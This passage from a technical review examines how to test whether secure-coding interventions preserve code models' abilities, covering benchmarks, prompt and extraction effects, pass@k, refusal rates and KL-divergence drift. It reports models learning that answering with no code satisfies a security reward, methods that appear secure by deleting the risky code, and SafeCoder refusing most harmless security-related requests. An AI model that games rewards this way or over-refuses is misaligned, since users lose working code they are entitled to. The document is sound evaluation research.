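$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

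A small fall in ability then lowers p in proportion to p(1 − p). If a falls by 0.2, the model's score drops by 5.0 points on problems it used to solve half the time, but by only 1.0 point on problems it solved 95% of the time. Results on the easier problems are also less noisy, which partly offsets the smaller drop, but detecting the same fall in ability still takes about five times as many of them.

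Non-inferiority tests do not guard against this. Two strong models rarely disagree on easy problems, so the flip rate is low, the interval is narrow, and the treated model can pass even with a strict margin. The result is valid for problems this easy, but it is weak evidence that the model can still solve the hardest problems it could solve before.

The ceiling is a serious problem for large commercial models. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, solved all but 17 HumanEval+ problems (89.6%) when Jadhav and colleagues tested it. Smaller open models score further below the ceiling. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 55.3% on HumanEval and 46.4% on half of MBPP. The base Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tested by Shan and colleagues solved 74% of HumanEval+ and 65% of MBPP+.

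In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) checked their security training on HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, harder versions of the benchmarks in which a model has to solve a problem and then reuse its own function in a more complex one. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct rose from 65.9% to 69.5% on HumanEval Pro and stayed at 64.8% on MBPP Pro. None of the three models they tested scored lower on either benchmark after the training. The starting scores were between 55% and 66%, so these tests were more likely to reveal a loss than a benchmark that the models had nearly solved.

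### Answers in the wrong format

Chu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at 61% on HumanEval, while Shan and colleagues measured it at 74% on HumanEval+. HumanEval+ uses the same problems with stricter tests, so the second score should have been lower. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but the prompt, the output limit and the rules for extracting code from a response can also change a score by that much.

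Jadhav and colleagues measured how much HumanEval+ scores change when the prompt varies but the model's weights stay fixed. They varied the output format (free text, JSON or XML), the role assigned to the model, and the urgency of the request. GPT-4o solved 79.3% of the problems with a plain prompt and 87.8% when the prompt also stressed the importance of the task and asked for care. That 8.5-point gain is larger than most changes that safety papers report. Across all 27 prompts, GPT-4o-mini's score ranged from 70.1% to 84.8%, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 84.8% to 90.9%.

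For GPT-4o-mini, a prompt combining JSON, an expert role and moderate urgency scored 12.2 points lower than their separate effects would predict. A prompt that added only extreme urgency scored 82.9%. Judging by the reported scores and odds ratio, the model failed 22 problems with the combined prompt that it solved with the urgency-only prompt, and solved 6 that it had failed. Jadhav and colleagues chose this pair of prompts because their scores were far apart, so the p-value of 0.004 overstates the evidence for a difference. Still, a safety researcher who tests with only one prompt may find a loss that would not appear with another.

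Some of these differences come from extracting the code. JSON stores a line break inside a string as a backslash and the letter n. Models sometimes escape it twice, which leaves the extracted program without real line breaks. Jadhav and colleagues found that nearly every such program failed until they corrected for this.

Extraction may also explain why the reasoning model o3-mini scored 59.8% with a plain prompt but averaged about 88% when it had to answer in JSON or XML. The researchers suggest that a fixed format complements the model's internal reasoning. Their extraction rules may also have often failed to find the code in its free-form answers. They recorded which extraction method each answer needed but do not report how many failures came from format.

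Using the same prompt for both models removes much of this variation, but it does not help if the intervention changes how the model writes its answers, as fine-tuning can. For example, a fine-tuned model might learn to put code fences (the marks that set code apart from ordinary text) around its answers. Fences are not valid Python, so those programs fail if the grading software does not strip them.

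The failures can be less obvious. Some HumanEval prompts define a helper function before the one the model must write. A fine-tuned model may return only the new function, and the program crashes if the grading software does not put the helper back. A treated model can also add an explanation after its code, or stop before the function is complete.

The error can also favour the treated model. If the reference model often wraps its code in text that the extraction rules mishandle, and safety training happens to teach a cleaner format, the score will rise. That rise could offset a real loss of coding ability.

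Researchers can test the format explanation by grading the same responses under several extraction rules. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) did this for a model whose code had mostly stopped being valid. Without extraction, only 0.04% of the responses could be read as Python, because of code fences and surrounding text. Taking the last fenced block raised this to 33.10%, and accepting any fenced block gave 33.12%. The base model's figure was 99.60% under both rules, so the choice of rule could not explain the fall. The likely cause was an extra closing bracket, which appeared in 98.6% of the 36,051 failures. Only one failure looked like an answer that had been cut off.

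Researchers should set the extraction rule before the test and apply it to both models. They should also read the programs for the problems that flipped between pass and fail. At a flip rate of 10%, HumanEval has about 16 of these, few enough to read in full. Researchers can then sort the failures by cause, such as wrong logic, a missing helper, stray text or unfinished code.

A format failure can still matter to users. If a company's software expects bare code and the treated model now adds a paragraph of advice, the software will break. Researchers should report such a failure as a change in format and give the score with and without the format repair.

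### One attempt or several?

Even with perfect tests and extraction, the choice of k in pass@k can hide a loss. For example, a researcher might sample ten programs for each of two problems. Before the intervention, the model solves each problem in 5 of its 10 attempts. Afterwards, it solves one problem in all 10 attempts and the other in none. Average pass@1 stays at 0.50, but average pass@5 falls from 0.996 to 0.50. Pass@5 was 0.996 for each problem because only one of the 252 possible sets of five programs consisted entirely of failures. After the intervention, it is 1 for one problem and 0 for the other.

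Pass@1 can also fall while pass@5 stays the same. If the number of correct programs for a problem drops from 8 of 10 to 6 of 10, pass@1 falls from 0.80 to 0.60, but pass@5 stays at 1.0 because only four programs fail, so any set of five must include a correct one.

| | Correct of 10, before | Correct of 10, after | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two problems | 5 and 5 | 10 and 0 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.996 → 0.50 |
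| One problem | 8 | 6 | 0.80 → 0.60 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@k with a large k measures how many it can solve at all. An intervention can change them by different amounts. Quan and colleagues report that their reinforcement learning improved a fine-tuned model's results by 5.77% with one program per task and by 3.55% with two. Training that makes a model more consistent may raise pass@1 while removing rare but correct solutions, and pass@1 alone would show only the gain.

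A large k gives wrong programs more chances to pass weak tests. In Liu and colleagues' results, the extra tests lowered sampled pass@1 by up to 19.3% of its value and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. Pass@k is also uninformative when the samples barely vary. Quan and colleagues report using a temperature of 0 for their general coding benchmarks and 64 samples for every pass@1 score. At that temperature the 64 programs would be nearly identical, so pass@5 would be almost the same as pass@1.

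The right k depends on how people use the model. Pass@1 suits a programmer who takes the first suggestion, while a larger k suits a system that generates many programs and keeps one that passes its own tests. Researchers can report both from the same samples. If they also release the number of correct programs for each problem, readers can compute pass@k for any k up to the number of samples. They can also check whether the model can no longer solve some problems even though its average score is unchanged.

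## Which coding losses fall outside these problems?

A safety intervention usually changes a model most in the situations its designers targeted. For secure coding, these involve programs that open files, start other programs, query databases or encrypt data. HumanEval and MBPP contain almost no such code, so a model could lose the ability to write database queries and still solve nearly all of their problems.

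The training data for these interventions is concentrated in the same kinds of task. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* trains on 803 pairs of secure and vulnerable programs covering nine types of weakness. Its test tasks include returning an image from a folder, running `ls` on a directory that the user names, and deleting an email address from a database. In tasks like these, the risky operation is also the useful one. A program that never accesses the database can't expose it to an attacker, so leaving the operation out is an easy way to look secure.

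Models learn to leave out code if training rewards it. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained code models with reinforcement learning, using a code scanner to decide which answers were secure. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, a model learned that an answer containing no code always passes. They changed the reward so that only secure code received the full amount, while a refusal without code received 0.8 because the model still has to turn down malicious requests.

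### Grading security and function on the same programs

Researchers have often measured security on one set of tasks and functional correctness on another, such as HumanEval. The two scores do not determine how many programs are both secure and working. Even on a single set of 100 programs, if 70 are working and 70 are secure, anywhere from 40 to 70 could be both.

The secure-and-correct rate is the share of generated programs that pass all the functional tests and have no detected vulnerability. When a model makes several attempts per task, researchers use the pass@k formula but count a program as a success only if it meets both conditions.

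The SAFE score is a softer measure that gives credit for partly working programs. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE as weighting a program's security by an exponential function of the share of functional tests it passes. A secure program that passes nine out of ten tests gets some credit under SAFE but none under the secure-and-correct rate.

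SAFE comes from Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), who rechecked four secure-coding methods in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. SVEN trains vectors that are placed before the prompt to steer the model. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model, CodeGuard+ constrains its decoding, and PromSec rewrites its prompt. Dai and colleagues applied these methods to five open models and also ran PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o.

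The researchers used two benchmarks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 practical Python tasks that use many software libraries, such as copying a spreadsheet into a new Excel file. SecCodePLT+, their extension of an existing security benchmark, has 1,201 tasks. They ran the functional tests and the security checks on the same programs, and counted a program as secure only if none of three scanners (CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit) raised a warning.

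GPT-3.5, the default model in PromSec's original evaluation, shows the problem clearly. These are its BigCodeBench results:

| Measure | Without PromSec | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| No warning from Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| No warning from Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Passes all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Secure and correct | 32.2% | 24.5% |
| SAFE | 44.5% | 38.1% |

PromSec improved security by about nine points when judged by either scanner alone. But the number of working programs fell from 579 to 361, and the number that were both secure and working fell from 367 to 279. SAFE fell by 14% in relative terms, although the paper's text gives the fall as 28%.

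Some of this damage did not come from fixing vulnerabilities. PromSec broke 115 of the 367 programs that already worked and had drawn no warning. This also happened with the open models. On DeepSeek-Coder, PromSec broke 70% of the programs that had been secure and working, SVEN broke 59%, CodeGuard+ 40% and SafeCoder 28%.

Dai and colleagues also read through the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had worked but drawn a warning, and that afterwards drew no warning but no longer worked. The reference model wrote 146 working programs with warnings. The table gives the number that each method turned into "secure" but broken programs, and the causes:

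| | SVEN | PromSec | CodeGuard+ | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Secure" but broken** | 69 | 63 | 31 | 20 |
| Risky code deleted | 52 | 58 | 21 | 12 |
| Nonsense output | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Code unrelated to the task | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Vulnerability that the scanners missed | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Other, such as a missing import | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In 143 of the 183 cases, the method had simply deleted the risky code. A model that does this may still be able to write the operation. But a user who asked for a program that runs a command gets one that doesn't, and no HumanEval problem would reveal the change.

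These results look far worse than those from SafeCoder's creators, in whose own tests it lost at most 2.7 points on HumanEval. However, Dai and colleagues did not run HumanEval on their treated models. BigCodeBench is both harder than HumanEval and closer to what the training targeted, and either difference could explain the larger losses. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the treated model's losses on risky and harmless tasks of equal difficulty.

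CodeGuard+, however, increased the share of working programs for CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Mistral. The researchers chose its constraints after scanning the reference model's programs for vulnerabilities. This gave it an advantage it would not have in normal use, where nobody knows in advance which weakness a program will have.

### How far the study can be trusted

The scanners make many mistakes. Dai and colleagues checked a small sample of programs by hand and reported results for 21 vulnerable programs and 21 sound ones. CodeQL missed 19 of the vulnerable programs, Bandit missed 18 and Bearer missed 12. Two language models used as judges flagged too many programs instead. One flagged all 42, and the other flagged 18 of the 21 sound ones. The security part of the secure-and-correct rate is therefore uncertain, but the finding that programs stopped working does not depend on scanners.

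It does depend on the functional tests, and a language model wrote the ones in SecCodePLT+. The researchers reviewed the model's test inputs and repaired faulty tests, but some poor ones may remain. The benchmark is also very hard. GPT-4o solved only 8.7% of the tasks, so any percentage of its working programs is calculated from about a hundred programs.

Some of the BigCodeBench percentages are based on even fewer programs. In the most dramatic case, CodeGuard+ on StarCoder, 80% of the working programs with warnings became "secure" but broken. The percentages for that model are consistent with a total of only five such programs, so the 80% may be four programs. The models are also several generations old, and most of the tasks are in Python.

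Another audit, *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, found the same kind of damage. Between 37% and 60% of the outputs that a method's evaluation had counted as secure did not work. The audit also found that static analysers, which examine code without running it, overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21.

### Methods that report gains on both

Developers of newer methods have responded by measuring the secure-and-correct rate themselves. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, fine-tune a model using signals from several of its upper layers, because traces of a vulnerability are often easier to detect there than in the last layer. While the model writes, DeepGuard also adds a fixed bias to its token scores, which favours tokens common in secure code. The task-vector method, SecVecCoder, changes only the weights:

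$$W=W_{\text{base}}+\tau_{\text{sec}}-1.5\,\tau_{\text{insec}}$$

Here τ_sec is the change in weights produced by training on secure code, and τ_insec is the change produced by training on vulnerable code.

Both studies use tasks from the CodeGuard+ benchmark, which shares its name with a decoding method. The table gives the rates before and after each intervention.

| Method | Model | Working programs (%) | Secure and correct (%) |
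|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuard | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 91.0 → 86.7 | 69.6 → 80.8 |
| DeepGuard | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 80.9 → 83.2 | 61.9 → 73.4 |
| DeepGuard | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 81.7 → 81.1 | 57.0 → 68.8 |
| DeepGuard | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.4 → 88.5 | 68.8 → 70.4 |
| DeepGuard | Seed-Coder-8B | 84.9 → 86.6 | 61.8 → 80.7 |
| Task vectors | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 88.8 → 91.5 | 66.5 → 90.4 |
| Task vectors | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.2 → 97.2 | 60.0 → 96.0 |
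| Task vectors | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 82.9 → 80.9 | 57.6 → 73.4 |
| Task vectors | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 87.8 → 84.2 | 66.1 → 68.2 |
| Task vectors | StarCoder2-3B | 89.4 → 89.2 | 61.2 → 74.8 |
| Task vectors | StarCoder2-7B | 88.2 → 88.4 | 58.2 → 70.6 |

The secure-and-correct rate rose in all eleven comparisons, so a model can become more secure without losing function. But the share of working programs fell in six comparisons. With DeepGuard, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's share of working programs fell by 4.3 points, while its secure-and-correct rate rose by 11 points because a larger share of the working programs were secure. That result is better for many users, but the model did not retain its full coding capability. A composite score such as the secure-and-correct rate can hide this loss, so a paper also has to report the share of working programs.

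The task-vector study also used only 17 tasks for these results, with 100 programs for each. As with HumanEval, extra samples cannot replace extra tasks. Each task accounts for 5.9 points, so the 36-point gain for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B equals about six tasks, and the 2.1-point gain for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B equals about a third of one.

The task-vector researchers also ran DeepGuard on 12 tasks involving weaknesses absent from its training data. It reduced the share of working programs in all six models. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the share fell from 63.3% to 39.0%, although every program that still worked was secure. Task vectors raised the share in all six models on the same tasks. With only 12 tasks, the size of these effects is very uncertain, but they suggest that a method can do the most harm just outside its training cases.

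In *CoGATE*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect such losses from co-decoding, in which a small security model suggests tokens to the main model. An existing rule accepts a suggestion more readily when the small model gives it a low probability, so near-random suggestions can fill the program when the task is unfamiliar. Their method ignores the small model when that model is unsure. They argue that separate tests of security and function can miss this fault if the tests cover only familiar weaknesses, on which the small model is confident.

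HumanEval revealed coding losses that the security tasks did not. With DeepGuard's token bias switched on, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B fell from 34.8% to 24.5% on HumanEval, and Seed-Coder-8B fell from 77.4% to 72.1%. On the security tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's share of working programs had barely changed, and Seed-Coder-8B's had risen. Switching the bias off raised Seed-Coder-8B's HumanEval score to 79.6% but DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's only to 29.4%, so part of the smaller model's loss may have come from the training. The task-vector study has no HumanEval or MBPP results, so it doesn't show whether its models got worse at ordinary coding.

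### Refusing legitimate requests

A model can also refuse to write code that it is still able to write. HumanEval has no problems that call for a port scanner or a script that tests passwords, so a model that refuses all such requests could score the same as before.

PurpCode's developers measured how often models refuse harmless requests. They used 750 harmless requests from the CyberSecEval benchmark that resemble requests for help with an attack. They also built another test, XSCode, from 589 short, harmless coding requests that contain security keywords. Six graduate students spent 24 hours in total choosing the XSCode requests from more than 3,000 candidates. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

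They compared three kinds of safety training on the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M:

| Measure (%) | Reference | SafeCoder | PROSEC | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval requests answered | 90.1 | 26.3 | 94.3 | 97.9 |
| XSCode requests answered with secure code | 83.9 | 51.1 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| MBPP+ | 68.5 | 59.0 | 70.9 | 66.4 |
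| CWEval, secure and correct | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

The SafeCoder model refused nearly three quarters of the harmless CyberSecEval requests. On a test that scored only security, 97.9% of its answers counted as secure, compared with 39.6% for the reference model. Liu, Diwan and colleagues conclude that its safety comes largely from refusing too much.

The HumanEval+ score did reveal the loss in this case, falling by 31 points. The score alone does not show whether the model refused those problems, wrote broken code or changed its output format. The result also shows that a method that caused only a small loss in its original tests may cause a larger one in another model.

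PROSEC and PurpCode answered more of the harmless requests than the reference model did, so safety training does not have to cause wrongful refusals. Their XSCode gains are harder to interpret because the score counts both refusals and insecure answers as failures. The CWEval scores all move in steps of four points, which fits a set of 25 tasks, so PurpCode's gain there would be a single task. PurpCode's drop on MBPP+ is about eight problems, and the paper does not report how many went from solved to unsolved or the reverse.

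A 32-billion-parameter version of PurpCode that had gone through only the first stage of training refused far more CyberSecEval requests than its reference model. Yet Liu, Diwan and colleagues say their experiments at that size confirmed their view that the training barely affected coding ability. If they had looked only at HumanEval+ and MBPP+, they could easily have skipped the reinforcement learning in the second stage.

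A refusal test should use requests from the model's intended users. A company whose customers defend networks needs to know whether the model will analyse malware or write a detection rule. The test should also check that the answers are correct, because a model can comply with a request but leave out the important part of the program.

### Long and multi-file work

Professional programmers usually change existing projects rather than write isolated functions, and a correct edit may depend on code in several files. An intervention could make a model worse at this work without affecting its ability to write short functions. For example, the model might lose track of earlier decisions or call functions that the project does not have.

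Small errors also accumulate more in long programs. If only one token were acceptable at each step, lowering its probability from 0.999 to 0.998 would cut the chance of correctly completing a 100-token function from 90% to 82%. For a 2,000-token code change, the chance would fall from 14% to 2%. Actual losses should be smaller, partly because a model that can run tests may repair its own mistakes. But a steady score on programs a few lines long is little evidence that performance on long programs is also steady.

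BigCodeBench is a practical first step, because its tasks use libraries and resemble the code that security training targets. Its 1,140 tasks support a margin of 2.3 points at a 10% flip rate, compared with 6.1 points for HumanEval. Newer security benchmarks also include tests that run the code. *SECODEPLT* now has more than 5,900 samples in Python, Java and C or C++. *Toward Secure Code Generation* introduces CodeSecEval, which has 255 Python tasks covering 77 types of weakness. Most of these tasks are much smaller than a change to a real project.

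SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of such changes. It has 500 tasks from real Python projects, and the model must edit each project so that its tests pass. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Both faults weaken before-and-after comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, as they do on HumanEval and MBPP.

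Passing tests is also a narrow standard for a change that other programmers must maintain. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the model's change. It could show that a model still passes tests but now writes needless security checks or ignores the project's conventions.

FrontierCode 2.0 is likely to be too difficult for small open models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a best score of 49.1%, from one of the strongest models available. A 7-billion-parameter model would probably solve too few of the tasks for a loss to be detectable. Researchers working with such models need multi-file tasks that the reference model completes about half the time.

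The safety interventions that researchers have tested on larger tasks mostly change the prompt. *RealSec-bench* (2026) uses tasks from real code repositories, and found that adding general security guidelines to the prompt often led to code that did not compile and did not reliably prevent vulnerabilities. SecurityBrief UK, a trade news site, describes another test on repository tasks. A reminder to follow good security practice improved results by 1 to 8 points, while an instruction to reason harder halved the number of working solutions and did not improve security.

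Changes to the weights have had less testing of this kind. The nearest example is Patir and colleagues' test on whole web applications, where a model fine-tuned for security did slightly better than the original. The published evaluations of SafeCoder, DeepGuard, SecVecCoder and PurpCode do not include SWE-bench Verified or FrontierCode. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their function-level tests do not cover vulnerabilities that depend on several files.

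Existing repository benchmarks may need changes to serve as retention tests. According to the *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), most security benchmarks of this kind focus on patching open-source projects or on work by agents, and few cover both writing new code and repairing old code under the same conditions. A useful test would give the model the same project, tools and time limit before and after the intervention, and would include ordinary features as well as security fixes.

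## What do flips and divergence show that a score does not?

Nobody can write graded tests for every kind of code a model might have to produce, but measuring drift needs no tests. Drift is the distance between the treated model's output probabilities and the reference model's. To measure it, a researcher runs both models over the same text and compares the probabilities they give to each next token. The text can be a database query, a deployment script, a long source file or a conversation about a bug. Drift therefore measures how much the model has changed, including on text that no benchmark grades, rather than how many problems it solves.

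An intervention can change a model without changing its score. If as many problems flip from pass to fail as from fail to pass, the score stays the same, but a count of flips shows the change. If the treated model solves the same problems with quite different programs, the flip count is zero too. In both cases the model's output probabilities change, and divergence measures that change.

Drift also gives more data per prompt. One HumanEval problem yields one pass or fail, whereas 200 answers of 100 tokens each yield 20,000 pairs of probability distributions to compare. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so these pairs carry less information than 20,000 independent ones would, but still far more than HumanEval's 164 passes and fails. However, drift measures only how much the model has changed, and a model that had become a better programmer would drift too.

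### KL divergence and total variation

At position t in a text, let p_t(v) be the reference model's probability for token v and q_t(v) the treated model's. The two usual measures of drift at that position are KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence and total variation:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{TV}_t=\frac12\sum_v\big|p_t(v)-q_t(v)\big|$$

Researchers usually report the average divergence over all positions. KL is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others, so it lies between 0 and 1.

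Suppose only two tokens are possible at a given position. Here are two ways in which an intervention could shift them:

| | Reference model | Treated model | KL (nats) | Total variation | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.037 | 0.10 | unchanged |
| Near tie | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.0008 | 0.02 | changed |

For the clear favourite, the sum is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.80) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20), or 0.106 − 0.069, which is about 0.037. This KL divergence is about 46 times as large as the near tie's, but only the shift in the near tie changes the program that greedy decoding writes. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that the top token can't change until total variation reaches half of its lead over the runner-up. The clear favourite leads by 0.80, so total variation would have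 to reach 0.40, compared with 0.01 in the near tie.

The larger shift still matters to anyone who samples, because at temperature 1 the model picks the less likely token twice as often as before.

### How KL adds up along a program

Because a program's probability is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and so is the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole programs. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use this to build an estimate from single positions:

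$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}_t\Big]$$

Here P and Q are the two models' distributions over programs, y is a program that the reference model writes, and each KL_t compares the models' next-token probabilities after the first t − 1 tokens of y. A divergence of 0.03 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 100-token program. The treated model then typically gives the reference model's program about a twentieth of its former probability (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The lost probability may have gone to programs that differ only in a variable name or a comment, so the drop does not mean that nineteen programs in twenty now fail.

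A small divergence can also accompany a large drop in correctness. In the simplified 100-token program from earlier, one token is right at each step, and its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98. If a single wrong token has all the remaining probability, KL is only 0.003 nats per token and 0.31 nats for the whole program, but the chance of writing the program correctly falls from 0.37 to 0.13.

Most papers report divergence as an average per token, which is better understood as a rate and differs from the divergence between whole programs. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) notes that calculating the whole-sequence version requires using text from the base model, not dividing by length, and including a term for where each sequence ends.

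Researchers can also estimate KL from the sampled tokens alone, by averaging the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each sampled token, but this estimate is noisy. In the clear-favourite example, the log ratio is +0.118 for 90% of tokens and −0.693 for the other 10%, which averages to 0.037 in the long run. A short test can therefore give a negative estimate, even though KL is never negative. Amini and colleagues instead sum over the whole vocabulary at each position. They prove that this never increases the variance, and it needs no extra computation because the models already produce all those probabilities.

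### How to measure drift

The first step in testing capability retention is to choose prompts that the treated model should handle exactly as before, including kinds of code that HumanEval and MBPP leave out. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), a study of repairs to tampered models, used 200 prompts for each case.

Drift on text that the intervention targets needs its own figure. A secure-coding method is supposed to change how the model writes a database query, so high drift there may mean the method worked, and low drift may mean it had no effect. A single average over targeted and other text could hide either result. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), for example, reports KL separately for harmless prompts and for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

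Next, the reference model writes an answer to each prompt, and both models read that answer one token at a time, a method called teacher forcing. If each model wrote its own answer, positions after the first differing token would not be comparable. The answers need a quick check because some models get stuck repeating themselves. When Felicio had chat models continue raw Wikipedia text, at least 99% of one model family's outputs were mostly repetition, which made the measurements on them useless. Putting the same excerpts inside the normal chat format fixed this. Human-written code is a useful second text because every model then reads identical tokens.

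For steering or constrained decoding, the treated model's probabilities must include the intervention. Constrained decoding sets the probability of a banned token to zero, which makes KL infinite wherever the reference model gives that token a nonzero probability. Total variation stays finite, as does the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each distribution from the midpoint between them. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports both measures for compressed models, over the full vocabulary and alongside accuracy.

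KL also depends on which model comes first. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.10, the treated model gives it 0.001, and one other token has the remaining probability under each model. With the reference model first, as in the formula above, KL is 0.37 nats. With the treated model first, it is 0.10 nats. Putting the reference model first gives most weight to what the treated model has stopped doing, which suits a test of retention. The opposite order, used in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, reacts more to new behaviour. A paper has to state which order it used, because the two values are not interchangeable.

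Truncating the token distribution has little effect on measured divergence. Felicio stored only the reference model's 64 most likely tokens and lumped the others together, which typically lowered KL by 0.3% and total variation by 0.1%. Rounding matters more. With 16-bit output scores, the top two tokens were exactly tied at about 1% of positions in a typical case, so the last step of the calculation should use 32-bit numbers.

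A mean divergence of 0.01 nats can come from a slight shift at every token or from a shift of 1 nat at one token in a hundred. The second is more likely to be a specific habit that the model has lost. Upper percentiles distinguish the two cases. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) computed the mean, the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles for compressed models in *Displacement Is Not Direction*. Averaging over all tokens, as in Felicio's study, gives long answers more weight than averaging first within each answer and then across answers, as in the study by Kim and colleagues.

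Researchers who can see only a model's text, for example through a commercial service, can still count flips on graded problems, compare the two models' outputs directly, or have a judge grade answers to ungraded prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes the last approach. It repeats the test on an unchanged model to see how much the judged results vary on their own, then tries the method on models with drift of known strength, made by fine-tuning on medical advice with different shares of subtly harmful answers. Using only text is much less sensitive than comparing probabilities, because a shift has to change the text before anyone can notice it.

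### Compressed models with the same accuracy

The argument for reporting flips and KL beside accuracy comes from work on compression. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed chat models of 6 to 70 billion parameters using six methods that store a model's numbers in fewer bits, then ran seven standard tests, none of them on code. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped, and only the mildest method kept flips negligible.

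It is surprising that losses and gains balance, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by how confident the model was before it was changed. On a set of four-option exam questions, Llama-2-70B's top option led the second by an average of 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. In one 4-bit version, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones did. At those rates, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right would lose 3 right answers and change about 5 wrong ones, of which a third or slightly more would become right. Its score would drop by about one question, although about five answers had flipped between right and wrong.

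HumanEval doesn't offer four answer options, so this explanation can't apply to it unchanged. But flips also occur outside multiple choice. Dutta and colleagues tested school mathematics problems where the model writes out its reasoning, and found that 12% to 30% of results flipped under two of the methods.

Versions with higher KL generally had more flips, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on the exam questions. Nikolić and colleagues found a similar link on code. They measured KL on Wikipedia text for 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another, and found rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.91 with the number of HumanEval problems that flipped. These correlations don't show whether the flips were losses.

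Perplexity, which some unlearning studies report as a check on general ability, is a poor substitute for flips or KL divergence. It depends on the average log probability of the text, so a drop in one token's probability can cancel a rise in another's, just as losses and gains cancel in a score. Dutta and colleagues point out that adding symmetric noise to every log probability leaves perplexity unchanged. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so changes at different positions cannot cancel.

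Dutta and colleagues have weaker evidence that users would notice the difference. GPT-4, grading 80 two-part conversations, scored the original Llama-2-70B at 7.43 out of 10 and the six compressed versions between 6.80 and 7.23. But some compressed versions of smaller models scored higher than their originals. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to noise in the grading, which could also explain part of the losses. They call flips "only a warning" that behaviour differs, and accept that accuracy may be enough if the model's real work closely resembles the benchmark.

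### Flips in a model that nobody changed

Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when the model hasn't changed. Rerunning their uncompressed Llama flipped 1.3% of its answers, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8%. Accuracy comparisons can start from the natural assumption that losses and gains are equally likely, but flip counts have no similar starting point because nobody expects exactly zero flips.

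They tested the informal limits in the paper by Dutta and colleagues as rules, counting a model as degraded if 5% of its answers flipped. This rule would have wrongly counted the compressed Llama from the earlier example as degraded, because 8.7% of its answers flipped even though its losses and gains balanced. It would also have missed the degradation in an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which flipped only 4.2% of its answers but lost 0.61 points, a drop that chance would produce about once in 75,000 tries.

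This is a good objection to using flips as a measure of lost accuracy, but a weaker one to using them as a measure of change, which is what Dutta and colleagues mostly propose. The 8.7% flip rate is well above what rerunning or moving the model produced, so the compressed version did behave differently, even though it was no worse on average.

To measure how many flips occur without the intervention, a researcher can run the reference model twice before comparing it with the treated model. All runs use the same hardware, number format and batch size, and the researcher reports the flip rates for both comparisons. If 2% of problems flip between the two reference runs and 10% flip between the reference and treated models, the intervention is responsible for most of the flips in the second comparison.

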